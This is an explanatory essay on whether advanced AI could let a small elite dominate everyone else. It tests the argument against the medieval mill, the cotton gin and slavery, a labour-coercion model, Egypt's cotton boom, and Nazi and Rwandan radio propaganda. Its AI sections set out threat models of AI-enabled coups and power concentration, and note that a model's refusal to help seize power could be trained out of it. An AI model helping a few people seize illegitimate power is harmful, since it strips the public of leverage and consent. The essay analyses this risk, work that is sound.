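# AI and Concentrated Power: What Earlier Technologies of Domination Show, and Whether a Universal Basic Income Would Help

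## The argument that AI could let a few people dominate the rest

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will let a narrow elite rule everyone else. Such an elite is small enough to act together and can impose decisions on other people without their consent. It might be the leaders of an AI company, a head of state with a few loyal aides, or the officers who command an army's automated weapons. In its profile *Extreme power concentration*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world and says it knows of only a few dozen people who work on it.

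Much of the debate is about history. People who fear that AI could let a few dominate the rest point to inventions that strengthened masters and rulers, such as the cotton gin, which made slavery in the American South more profitable, and radio, which brought propaganda into the home. Sceptics answer that other inventions weakened masters and rulers, or that the familiar examples are weaker evidence than they seem.

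Power over others is the ability to get one's way even when they resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. A manager who decides which staff work on Christmas Day, whatever they prefer, has a little of this power.

Leverage is what people can withhold from those who rule or employ them, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience. The only cook in a busy restaurant has a lot of leverage on a Friday evening. How much people can gain from their leverage depends on their outside option, which is how well off they would be if they refused. A cook with another job waiting can bargain harder than one with rent due.

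Coercion means using or threatening force to make people accept terms they would otherwise refuse, as when a gang collects "protection" money from a shopkeeper. Offering a very low wage to someone with no savings is not coercion in this sense, though the person may feel just as unable to say no.

### The steps of the argument

1. Rulers and employers have always needed many people to cooperate. Armies need soldiers, governments need officials and taxpayers, businesses need workers, and all of these people can refuse.
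2. Technologies change how much cooperation rulers and employers need, and how cheaply they can compel it.
3. Advanced AI could replace workers, soldiers, officials and propagandists at once, which would leave most people with little to withhold.
4. Only a few organisations control the most capable AI.
5. So the people who run those organisations, or who gain control of them, could dominate the rest.

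There is good historical evidence for the claim about cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize a state, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) describes how founders of colonies in what became the United States and Australia tried and failed to run them for the benefit of a few. They failed partly because poorer European settlers could move away to open land, and partly because the authorities were reluctant to treat these settlers as harshly as they treated the native population. In colonial Barbados, by contrast, English planters held their estates securely while the enslaved majority had no right even to their own labour.

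80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who recruits on that scale has to convince people that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would reduce or remove that need.

Watermills replaced hand milling and the printing press replaced scribes, but each machine took over one kind of work, and rulers still needed people for the others. On this account, AI is new because it could take over many kinds at once. The argument depends heavily on that forecast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed the reasoning of guests on a long-running interview podcast and found that optimists and pessimists about AI's risks to jobs and human survival differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts. Arguments like this are therefore easier to judge one premise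 at a time.

Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres that AI models need. But owning the hardware is far from ruling a country. The three companies compete with one another and operate under laws they did not write. Narrow control would lead to domination only if the few who hold it acted together, or one of them pulled far ahead, and nobody stopped them in time.

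80,000 Hours concedes in its profile that laggards may catch up with the leading developer, that competition may give everybody very capable models, and that AI may make governments more transparent. People who hold power today also have strong reasons to fight a rival who threatens to take it. The remaining worry is speed, because institutions that could adapt over fifty years may not be able to do so in five.

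A few people could use AI that does as it is told to dominate the rest, which is a different danger from AI pursuing its own goals against its makers. If engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, they would remove the danger of rebellion but might make the danger of domination worse, because soldiers' ability to disobey has helped hold rulers back.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has tried to restore some of that disobedience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage from it that likens Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The aim is sensible, but whoever controls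 a model's training can presumably train the refusal out of it.

### *Power and Progress* and the medieval mill

In *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2023) argue from history that new technology can serve a narrow elite or bring prosperity to most people, depending on who makes the choices about it. They argue that elites steer technology to their own advantage unless others are strong enough to check them.

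*Power and Progress* challenges the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise when output per worker rises. In a lecture with the same title, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) explain how this can fail to happen. Total wages equal national output multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. In their model, automation always lowers the labour share, so workers as a group gain only if output grows enough to make up for it. For example, if output rises by 5% but the labour share drops from 60% to 55%, total wages fall by nearly 4%.

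Higher productivity can also fail to raise wages where workers cannot bargain for a share of the gains, most obviously where employers can use force. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) apply this point to AI, and think wages are unlikely to rise with productivity when workers lack bargaining power.

Medieval farming is one of their examples. Ploughs, crop rotation and mills improved, but by their account peasants got almost nothing from it while the nobility took the gains and cathedrals went up. Mills show how this could happen. A watermill could have saved households the time they spent grinding grain by hand. *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill* (Winter, 2026) describes a custom that stood in the way, "suit of mill", under which a lord could compel the inhabitants of his manor to grind their grain at his mill, where the miller kept part of every load as a toll.

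The toll ranged from a thirtieth of the grain to a tenth, according to Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*, and lords enforced it. St Albans Abbey confiscated four handmills at a single sitting of its court in the 13th century. On a Bedfordshire manor in 1290, Richard of Sharnbrook had to pay sixpence for failing to use the lord's mill. The abbey's court, not the watermill itself, forced peasants to use the lord's mill by taking away the handmills they could have used at home.

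Historians disagree about how heavy the burden was. According to Winter, Marc Bloch and Pierre Dockès saw suit of mill as pure exploitation, while Richard Holt thought it bound only unfree tenants. John Langdon later showed that free tenants owed it too. But he also estimated that manorial mills made up only about 40% of the milling sector in 14th-century England south of the Humber, and not all of those enforced the custom. Tenants could usually go elsewhere if the lord's mill was out of repair or could not serve them within a day or two. The mill is therefore a fair example of a lord using law to capture the gains from a machine, though the lord's control was far from total.

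### Smith's objections and Farrell's reply

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, published *Book review*, a long and mostly hostile response, about nine months after the book came out. He complains that many of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples don't support their claims. They list artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, because the same chemistry went into poison gas in the First World War. Smith replies that, by common estimates, the fertiliser keeps about half of humanity alive. They also blame textile machinery for the poverty of early industrial Britain. Smith points out that China later built a garment industry on newer versions of those machines, and its garment workers' wages rose sharply.

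Even the British case is disputed. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that workers' average real incomes did not rise between the mid-18th century and the 1840s, though they acknowledge a debate. Smith cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by about 16%. Wages therefore grew by only about 0.2% a year, which few weavers would have noticed. But on these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did, and much less because an elite kept the gains.

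These objections weaken claims about wages more than claims about domination. Chinese garment workers grew much better off under a one-party state that gave them no vote on who ruled them. Income and power can change independently, which also matters for proposals such as a universal basic income.

Smith also doubts that anyone can choose from a "menu" of technologies, some good for workers and some bad. By Smith's reading, the book has no example of a union or government pushing a company to choose a different technology. The closest case is the American car workers' union, which Acemoglu and Johnson credit with fighting General Motors for training and new tasks as the factories automated. Smith replies that training people to run a machine is not the same as deciding which machine to build. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that societies can steer invention more than the claim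 that they can steer who benefits.

Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith calls this close to a tautology, since whoever ends up with the bread must have had the power. His more serious objection is that the definition puts persuasion in an open society, such as technology enthusiasts winning a public argument, in the same category as slavery and feudalism.

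Within weeks, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) replied in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* that the book does not treat successful persuasion as luck. Some people reliably get a hearing because they have money, connections and prestige, or because they decide what is up for discussion. Farrell's best evidence is a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended free-market economics seminars funded by right-wing foundations. The seminars had measurable long-term effects on the decisions of those judges and of judges who worked with them. Such influence can reinforce itself when a technology enriches certain people, their wealth buys them an audience, and the audience helps them decide which technology comes next.

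Farrell is more convincing on whether unequal influence is real, but Smith is right that it needs a separate name. A judge can sit through a seminar and leave unconvinced, while an enslaved worker could not leave the plantation. Farrell concedes that Smith is right about Henry Ford. The book praises Ford for cooperative relations with his workers, but his hired men attacked their union organisers. Farrell leaves most of Smith's objections to the historical cases unanswered in this exchange.

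### The selection problem

A list of technologies that helped tyrants proves little, because someone could make an equally long list of technologies that harmed them. A fair test has to count both kinds, and especially the cases in which the same technology strengthened rulers in one setting and weakened them in another.

The economist Paul Seabright, who reviewed *Power and Progress* for the TLS (2023), points out that spears, bows and arrows gave the weak a better chance against the strong than clubs had, and so spread power more evenly in prehistoric communities without anyone planning it. Seabright also rejects the book's picture of medieval peasants held down by their lords. Real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death of the 1340s, and fell again more than a century later as the population recovered. This weakens the book's historical argument, but it also supports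 the idea that people have leverage when those above them need their work, since the plague had made workers scarce.

Mills could both strengthen and weaken a lord's power. A lord could own the river that drove a watermill but not the wind, so windmills made his milling monopoly easier to escape. Wind-Works' *European Traditional Windmills & Windmill Liberation* recounts how lords and churchmen feared losing their milling rights if commoners had windmills. But they could use their authority to suppress the new mills. In 1191, Mills Archive records, Abbot Samson of Bury St Edmunds ordered the destruction of a windmill that Herbert the dean had built without permission.

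Early mill owners imposed long hours and harsh discipline on workers who could not organise. But the factories also brought those workers together, and the radical John Thelwall saw the political potential in this: "every large workshop and manufactory is a sort of political society". Acemoglu and Johnson quote this line and argue that crowding workers into factories and cities helped produce the unions and the wider franchise of the later 19th century.

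Even a fair count of cases can't show whether a technology made rulers strong, because rulers who are already strong may be the first to get it. Researchers can address this problem with a natural experiment, which uses an accident of geography, weather or law to separate cause from coincidence. Acemoglu, Johnson and James Robinson used differences in European settlers' death rates from disease to estimate how colonial institutions shaped later prosperity. Those rates varied widely between colonies and affected where Europeans settled in large numbers.

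## How the cotton gin expanded slavery

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Eli Whitney patented a new kind in the United States in 1794, and it became the standard example of a labour-saving machine that strengthened masters. The gin saved labour only in cleaning the cotton. Cheaper cleaning made planting and picking more profitable, and enslaved people did most of that work in the American South.

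According to *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, a worker cleaning cotton by hand needed hours to produce a single pound of fibre, while a gin could produce more than 50 pounds a day. Seeds made up about three-quarters of the weight of the older varieties, so someone who picked 50 pounds in a day brought in about 12 pounds of fibre. If cleaning took three hours a pound, one day's picking left 36 hours of cleaning, which a gin could finish in a quarter of a day.

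Planters could now sell far more cotton, so they planted more. But people still had to clear, plant, weed and pick each extra acre. Inventors tried and failed to build harvesting machines before the Civil War, and the mechanical cotton picker spread only in the 20th century.

Picking was the tightest limit on cotton production. In the early 1820s, a worker could pick only half to three-quarters of the acreage they could plant and tend (Olmstead and Rhode 2008, *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*). The harvest ran from late August into December or later, and planters sent children and old people into the fields too. A planter who wanted to sell more cotton therefore needed more pickers or had to make each one pick more.

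### Output, population and prices

American cotton output grew about sixtyfold between 1800 and 1860, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (2010). In *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* (2016), the historian Edward Baptist puts the 1860 crop at over two billion pounds. By his count, the number of enslaved people in cotton-growing areas rose from about 50,000 around 1805 to two million in 1860.

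The South's enslaved population grew from 700,000 before Whitney's patent to more than three million in 1850. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) count 1.94 million enslaved workers aged 16 to 50 in 1860. They assign about four-fifths of these workers to agriculture, assuming that enslaved people worked in the same trade as their owner.

Growth in the enslaved population is weak evidence of the gin's effect, though. The United States banned its citizens from the Atlantic slave trade after 1807, and smugglers brought in very few people, so most of the later growth came from births.

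Prices are better evidence, because the price of an enslaved man depended on what a buyer expected to extract from his work. Olmstead and Rhode find that the real price of men in their prime rose by 1.9% a year from 1804 to 1860, nearly tripling. Over the same years the enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year. Having more people for sale would by itself have lowered the price, so planters' demand must have grown faster than the population.

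This happened while the real price of cotton was falling by about 0.5% a year. Planters would still pay more for enslaved people because each one was producing so much more cotton.

### How much of this was the gin's doing?

Long before Whitney built his gin, people in India and China used roller gins, which squeeze the seeds out between two rollers, and the device reached the Americas from India, as Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-Handedly Started the Civil War* recounts. Roller gins worked well on Sea Island cotton, which has smooth black seeds but grew only near the coast. Upland cotton could grow across the interior, but its common varieties had fuzzy seeds that clung to the fibre.

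Whitney's machine made it cheap to clean those varieties, but it damaged the fibre. John Lienhard of the University of Houston notes that a gentler design by Hogden Holmes, with fine-toothed circular saws, eventually replaced it.

The historian Angela Lakwete doubts that cleaning cotton limited its production as much as the usual story suggests. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, she points out that the British textile industry grew from the 16th century through the 18th without any change in the principle of ginning. Planters grew cotton on more land, and roller gins supplied enough fibre.

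Olmstead and Rhode call her case strong, and some of their evidence supports it. French colonists in the Mississippi Valley were already selling a smooth-seeded cotton that a roller gin could clean. Even some upland plants had smooth seeds, but these plants were usually less productive. When a grower planted fuzzy and smooth seeds from the same row, fibre made up 40% of the weight of the crop grown from fuzzy seeds and only 28% of the crop grown from smooth ones. Without Whitney's gin, planters could probably have expanded inland, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

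They also needed buyers. Without British spinning mills, few people would have wanted to buy the cotton that the gin cleaned. The mills needed far more fibre than Britain could have grown. Baptist reports that replacing American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

The United States and its settlers took the land from Native nations. In the early 1790s planters grew most American cotton near the coast of Georgia and South Carolina. By 1859 the centre of production lay just inside Mississippi, and the original southern states grew less than a quarter of the crop.

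Slave traders and migrating owners supplied the workers by moving about a million enslaved people from the older states to the newer ones. Banks made the trade easier by accepting enslaved people as security for loans. Baptist closely follows the account of Charles Ball, a skilled worker in Maryland with a wife and children. In 1805 a trader bought Ball and marched him 500 miles in chains to a cotton plantation in South Carolina.

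The cotton gin could spread slavery only because the law allowed it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, the economic historian Gavin Wright argues that cotton, unlike sugar, had no built-in technological link to slavery. If the Constitution had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have grown the cotton, much as they settled Ohio and Illinois, where federal law banned slavery. Planters used enslaved workers because they already owned them and were looking for profitable ways to use them.

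Wright's argument is about what could have happened, but slave plantations actually grew about 95% of American cotton in the 1850s. The gin made slavery much more profitable in a place where it was already legal. That claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that the gin caused slavery to spread.

### Seeds or whips

Planters also got more cotton out of each worker. Olmstead and Rhode collected records from 142 plantations, with 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. They estimate that the average picker brought in 28.1 pounds a day in 1801 and 114.2 pounds in 1862, about four times as much. Pickers still worked by hand, so the gin can't explain the increase.

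They credit new varieties of cotton for most of it. In 1806 Walter Burling obtained seeds in Mexico City and passed them to a neighbour in Natchez, Mississippi. Breeders crossed the Mexican plants with local ones, and by the late 1820s a hybrid called Petit Gulf was winning praise. The new plants had large bolls that opened wide, so people could pull the fibre out faster. Fibre also made up about a third of the raw cotton's weight, compared with a quarter in the older plants.

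Olmstead and Rhode considered whether picking sped up simply because planters drove enslaved people more effectively or more cruelly. If so, it should have sped up on Sea Island plantations too. But picking speeds there hardly changed between 1800 and 1860, and nobody praised new Sea Island varieties for being easier to pick.

Baptist attributes this mainly to violence. On the plantations he describes, each person had a daily quota. Each evening an overseer weighed the baskets and whipped anyone who fell short. Once people could meet the quota, he raised it. Ball picked 38 pounds on his first day and understood that this was now his minimum. Israel Campbell's owner in Mississippi set him a quota of 100 pounds and promised "as many lashes as there were pounds short". About fifty survivors described quotas and whippings of this kind, some in books and others in interviews in the 1930s.

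In the blog post *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”*, Baptist (2015) criticizes the comparison with Sea Island cotton. Planters on the coast used the task system, which let workers stop after finishing a fixed amount, and enslaved communities there had long resisted any increase. Inland, enslaved people picked until dark no matter how much they had already picked. The two groups of plantations therefore differed in how they forced people to work as well as in what they grew. This objection is fair and makes the comparison much weaker.

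A commenter under the post replied that picking also sped up on inland plantations in the older states, by about 1.5% a year compared with 2.1% in the newer ones. But that doesn't refute Baptist, because planters in the older states also used quotas and whips, including on the South Carolina plantation where Ball was enslaved.

Comparisons within a single plantation are more useful. In 1847, workers on Lewis Stirling's plantation in Louisiana picked a new cotton variety called Mastodon on four of the season's 86 picking days. Olmstead and Rhode compared the same 58 people across the season and found that they picked 32% faster on those days. The overseer is unlikely to have been that much more brutal on exactly those four days, so the new variety is the more likely explanation.

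At Oakland, another Louisiana plantation, enslaved workers picking an older variety of cotton averaged 74 pounds a day in October in the 1810s. Over two days in October 1866, after slavery had ended, 20 freed men and women averaged 157 pounds a day. The sample is tiny, but they picked twice as fast as the enslaved workers had, and no owner could legally whip them for missing a quota.

Baptist makes two other arguments. British officials took American seeds, gins and even planters to India, and still could not compete with the South. And picking rates in the United States seem to have stopped rising after emancipation. The Indian case is weak evidence because breeders had spent decades adapting cotton to American conditions, so there was little reason to expect it to do as well in India. The change after 1865 is harder to dismiss, though war and the upheaval that followed could also explain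 it.

Another commenter on Baptist's post noted that planters already had whips and record books in the first decade of the century. Violence could therefore explain sixty years of growth only if it became more effective each decade, and there is little direct evidence that it did. This may be the biggest gap in Baptist's case. Olmstead and Rhode (2018) go further in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, accusing Baptist of mishandling historical evidence.

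Both sides agree that planters whipped people for picking too little. Olmstead and Rhode themselves cite an Alabama planter who in 1834 threatened to whip anyone who brought in less than 100 pounds. Improved seeds are the better explanation for why picking got faster, but they don't explain why people picked from dawn until dark. Planters forced them to, and the improved seeds gave planters more to gain from doing so.

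### Why more valuable work can make a worker worse off

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a three-step model of how an employer decides how much force to use.

1. The employer chooses a level of "guns", *g*. These stand for anything that makes refusing costly, such as weapons, guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. The employer also offers a wage if the job succeeds and threatens a punishment if it fails.
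2. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses suffers *g* and then escapes to the outside option, *u*, and so ends up with *u* − *g*.
3. A worker who accepts chooses how much effort, *a*, to make. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the job succeeds. Success is worth *Px* to the employer, who sells *x* units of output at price *P*. Failure is worth nothing.

The employer has no reason to offer more than the minimum the worker will accept, so the worker's welfare is exactly *u* − *g*, and every extra gun lowers it.

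Guns are most useful to an employer who wants a lot of effort, because they let the employer pay less each time the worker succeeds, and a worker who tries harder succeeds more often. So when effort becomes more valuable, the employer also buys more guns.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose effort costs the worker *a*²/2, guns cost the employer *g*², and the outside option is 0.05. The employer's profit is then:

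(*Px* − *u*)*a* − *a*² + *a*³/2 + *ag* − *g*²

An extra unit of guns brings in *a* and costs 2*g*, so the employer stops buying when *g* = *a*/2. Substituting this into the profit and choosing the most profitable level of effort gives *Px* − *u* = 1.5*a*(1 − *a*). Suppose the value of a success rises from 0.185 to 0.29, as it might when a gin makes picked cotton cheaper to clean.

| | Before | After |
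|---|---|---|
| Value of a success, *Px* | 0.185 | 0.29 |
| Effort, *a* | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Guns, *g* | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Worker's average wage | 0.0095 | 0.026 |
| Worker's welfare, *u* − *g* | 0 | −0.05 |
| Employer's profit | 0.0065 | 0.022 |

The employer's profit more than triples. The worker's average wage nearly triples too, but the worker is worse off because the extra effort and harsher punishment for failure outweigh the money. A free worker would normally gain from moving to a more productive employer, whereas a coerced worker loses. High pay, or a decent ration of food and clothing, is therefore poor evidence that forced workers were well treated.

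If *Px* falls below 0.05, the employer can't profit from the worker even by using force, so the employer buys no guns and hires nobody. The worker then gets the outside option of 0.05, which is more than the worker gets in either column of the table.

The model also helps explain some of what happened on plantations. John Brown, who was enslaved in Georgia, described how his owner got the strongest workers to race each other for a prize such as an old hat, then used the winner's speed to set the standard for everyone else. Enslaved people therefore had good reason to hide how fast they could pick. In the model, too, workers face more coercion when they become more useful to their present employer. The same reasoning applies to the domestic slave trade, because a buyer who could get more out of a person also had more reason to use force.

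Improving the outside option helps a coerced worker in two ways. The worker has something better to escape to, and the employer buys fewer guns in response. In the example, with *Px* at 0.29, raising *u* from 0.05 to 0.08 lifts the worker's welfare from −0.05 to about −0.004, a gain of about one and a half times the rise in *u*.

The chance of escape also mattered in the real South. Allen and colleagues find that enslaved workers tended to live farther from the free states than free workers did, which made running away harder. They also compare what the US Army paid for free workers and for hired enslaved workers who did the same job at the same fort, and estimate that owners kept 82% of the value of an enslaved person's work. Owners would have had to pay enslaved people nearly 1,200% more to get them to do the same work voluntarily.

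In their model of the 1860 economy, emancipation eliminates slaveholders' profits but raises national output by 9.1%, as freed people move to better places and jobs. The exact figure depends on their assumption that the economy would have been efficient without slavery. The gain is consistent with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result that coercion always reduces total welfare, because employers use up resources just to transfer wealth from workers to themselves.

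### When scarce workers gain and when they lose

Labour scarcity helped workers in Western Europe after the Black Death, but it can also give employers a stronger motive to use force. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers there can demand high wages. Caribbean planters fit this pattern when they brought enslaved workers to islands whose populations had collapsed after Europeans arrived.

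Acemoglu and Wolitzky reconcile the two cases. A shortage of workers makes what they produce more expensive, which raises *Px* and encourages coercion. It also improves the workers' alternatives, which raises *u* and discourages coercion. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger and decreases if the second is.

In Western Europe after the plague, a serf could run away to a town that needed workers. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its landlords could sell grain to the West at good prices. Landlords there tightened serfdom when the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible reading of the history and do not test it directly. If they are right, people whose labor is needed gain leverage only when they also have somewhere else to go.

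### Egypt's cotton boom

Egypt's cotton boom in the 1860s makes a good second test because Egyptian landowners did not cause it. The American Civil War disrupted the South's exports, cotton prices soared, and by 1865 Egypt had quadrupled its production.

Any Egyptian landowner with enough money could buy enslaved people, most of whom traders brought from what is now Sudan. The ruling elite could also use the state's soldiers to force local villagers to work on its estates.

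Both kinds of coercion appear to have grown. The rural enslaved population rose from about 40,000 in the census of 1848 to about 145,000 in that of 1868, or from 1% to 3% of rural people. Households in good cotton districts gained an average of 0.19 more enslaved people than households in districts with little or no cotton, a difference about four times the average number of enslaved people per rural household in 1848.

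Village headmen, the largest landholders outside the elite, bought most of the enslaved people. In good cotton districts, each headman's household gained about three more enslaved people than those elsewhere. The elite's estates in those districts each added about 61 more local people than estates elsewhere. Headmen bought the most people in cotton districts where the elite already had large estates, probably because the elite had taken villagers the headmen might otherwise have hired.

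As the model predicts, landowners used more force when *Px* rose. Workers who remained free seem to have done better. The average daily wage of farm labourers rose from 0.72 piasters around 1840 to 1.85 in 1873, though these figures don't allow for inflation.

The evidence covers 25 rural districts and includes only one census from before the boom, so it can't show whether slavery was already growing faster in the cotton districts. The censuses also don't record who was on an estate against their will. The main signs of force are that estates in cotton districts took on more soldiers and guards, and that the ruler had taken more of the estate land from taxpaying peasants.

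Egypt abolished slavery in 1877 under British pressure, and its cotton exports kept growing. This supports Wright's view that cotton did not depend on slavery, although the elite went on forcing villagers to work for decades afterwards.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Whitney's gin took over one stage of the work and left people to do the rest, so planters wanted more workers. AI could have the same effect in a trade where it speeds up one stage and people still have to do the next. If software doubled the number of orders a warehouse could process but people still had to pack the boxes, the owner would need more packers. The packers might get higher wages if they could leave for another job, but they might just have to work faster if their employer had taken their passports.

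But people mostly fear that AI will do the packing too, which would lower *Px*, the value of a person's work to an employer. An employer who can get the same work from a machine for less has little reason to hire anyone, let alone pay guards to force people to work. Advanced AI could therefore weaken the motive that led planters to buy and whip people.

It could also leave people with much less than the 0.05 in the example. The model's unwanted worker does well enough because there is a job elsewhere. If AI cut the demand for human work across the economy, *u* would fall, and refusing to work would no longer hurt an employer. People would then have to live on their savings, their families, or whatever those who controlled the machines agreed to give them.

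## Radio, television and AI as means of persuasion

A ruler who can persuade people to cooperate needs fewer guards to force them. Radio, which spread in the 1920s, suited central control better than print did. A dissident can hide a small printing press, but a powerful transmitter is expensive, and anyone with a directional aerial can trace it. Stations on the same frequency also interfere with each other, so states license broadcasters and can refuse licences to opponents. An extra listener costs the broadcaster nothing, and listeners can't answer back.

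### German radio before and after 1933

Germany's governments had centralised radio before the Nazis took it over, as Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) describe in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*. Nine regional companies ran the early stations, and a 1926 rule banned political programmes. In 1929 the government began using radio to campaign against a referendum on war reparations that the Nazis and other nationalists had organised. From then on radio carried pro-government news, and the Nazis got almost no airtime. In 1932 the government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry, and the minister ordered a daily "Government Hour".

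President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis gained control of the whole radio system. Earlier governments had never let Hitler speak on the radio, but he now spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi politicians made 28 appearances in that campaign, compared with four in the previous ten years. They kept every other party off the air except their coalition partner.

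Adena and colleagues estimated radio's effect on votes by comparing how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and poor reception. They calculated each district's signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They used signal strength rather than radio ownership because radio owners were richer and more likely to live in cities, so their votes might have differed anyway. Transmitters stood near big cities, so the study also allowed for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion and voting in 1924, before most people could listen.

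The best evidence that radio itself affected the Nazi vote is that the effect changed direction. Signal strength had no relation to the vote in 1928, when radio carried no politics. Where reception was good, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in September 1930, after the government had begun its radio campaign, but faster in March 1933. A hidden difference between districts could explain this only if it held the Nazis back in 1930 and began to help them just as they took over the stations.

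| Election | Whom radio favoured | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Adena and colleagues also followed districts as new transmitters opened between 1930 and 1932. Where the predicted share of households with a radio subscription rose by 8.2 percentage points, the Nazi vote fell by 1.9 points relative to other districts.

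Radio added 2.9 points to the Nazis' vote share in 1933, about a quarter of their gain since the previous November. Hitler was already chancellor, and his party would have come first without radio. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democrats' meetings. Radio had worked against the Nazis for more than three years, but its effect reversed within five weeks of their taking control of the stations.

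Radio seems to have worked better against the Nazis than for them. If four voters listened for each radio subscription, broadcasts persuaded about 37% of their audience not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, but only about 10% to vote for the Nazis in 1933. The Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Winning votes for a party is also harder than putting people off it.

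Joining a party is a sign of stronger commitment. In 1932 radio reception made no clear difference to how many people joined the Nazi party, but from February to May 1933 more people joined where reception was good. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the new members in the first two months of Nazi radio to the broadcasts. That figure comes from comparing Germany as it was with a Germany without radio. Even the worst-served district had some listeners, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

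After 1933 the Nazis tried to enlarge their radio audience by having a cheap receiver mass-produced and making it a crime to listen to foreign stations. The share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% by 1938. Antisemitic propaganda intensified over the same years, though not steadily.

To measure radio's effect, Adena and colleagues counted Jews deported up to 1942, because most early deportations followed denunciations by other Germans. They also counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, officials deported 21% more Jews and residents wrote 22% more letters. The average city had about 12 deportations and fewer than two letters. Radio had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because party officials organised those themselves.

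In some cities the propaganda backfired. Adena and colleagues compared cities that had a Jewish community in the 14th century, when mobs in many towns blamed Jews for the Black Death and killed them. In cities with no such pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. In cities that had pogroms, the propaganda was 2.6 to 3.8 times as effective as in the average city.

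The researchers suggest that people who knew the claims about Jews were false thought less of the regime for making them. Radio probably changed some minds, in both directions, because if it had only let people know that they could attack Jews without punishment, it should not have reduced hostility anywhere. However, a massacre six centuries earlier is a crude measure of what people believed in the 1930s. When Adena and colleagues instead measured antisemitism by votes for an antisemitic party in 1924, propaganda again worked best in the most antisemitic places, but in the least antisemitic ones it mostly had no effect rather than reducing hostility.

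### Did radio cause the killing in Rwanda?

Extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in July 1993. After they seized the government in April 1994, the station spoke for them. By July, militias, soldiers and civilians had killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and made clear that the government would not punish anyone who did.

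Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment, because a hill may block a radio signal to one village but not to a neighbouring village equally far from the transmitter. He calculated RTLM's coverage in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same small administrative area. He measured participation in the violence using the records of local courts, which prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised militia violence and 432,000 for violence committed as individuals.

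Courts prosecuted 12% to 13% more people where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation higher. Coverage by another station, which did not call for killing, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

Much of this effect was on people who could not hear the station. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had reception, and Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts added 16,000 militia members in this way, compared with 6,000 through reception in their own villages. RTLM seems to have won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

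In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular idea that the radio station RTLM was a "radio machete" that drove ordinary people to kill. Most of the killing took place in April, but RTLM's most extreme known broadcasts came from mid-May onwards. The international tribunal that convicted the station's founders listed only about ten cases in which attacks followed the broadcast of a name or place, mostly in and around the capital, Kigali.

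Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. Only 15% of those who answered said that radio had led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said they were talked into it by officials, local notables or groups of violent men who came to their homes, markets or bars.

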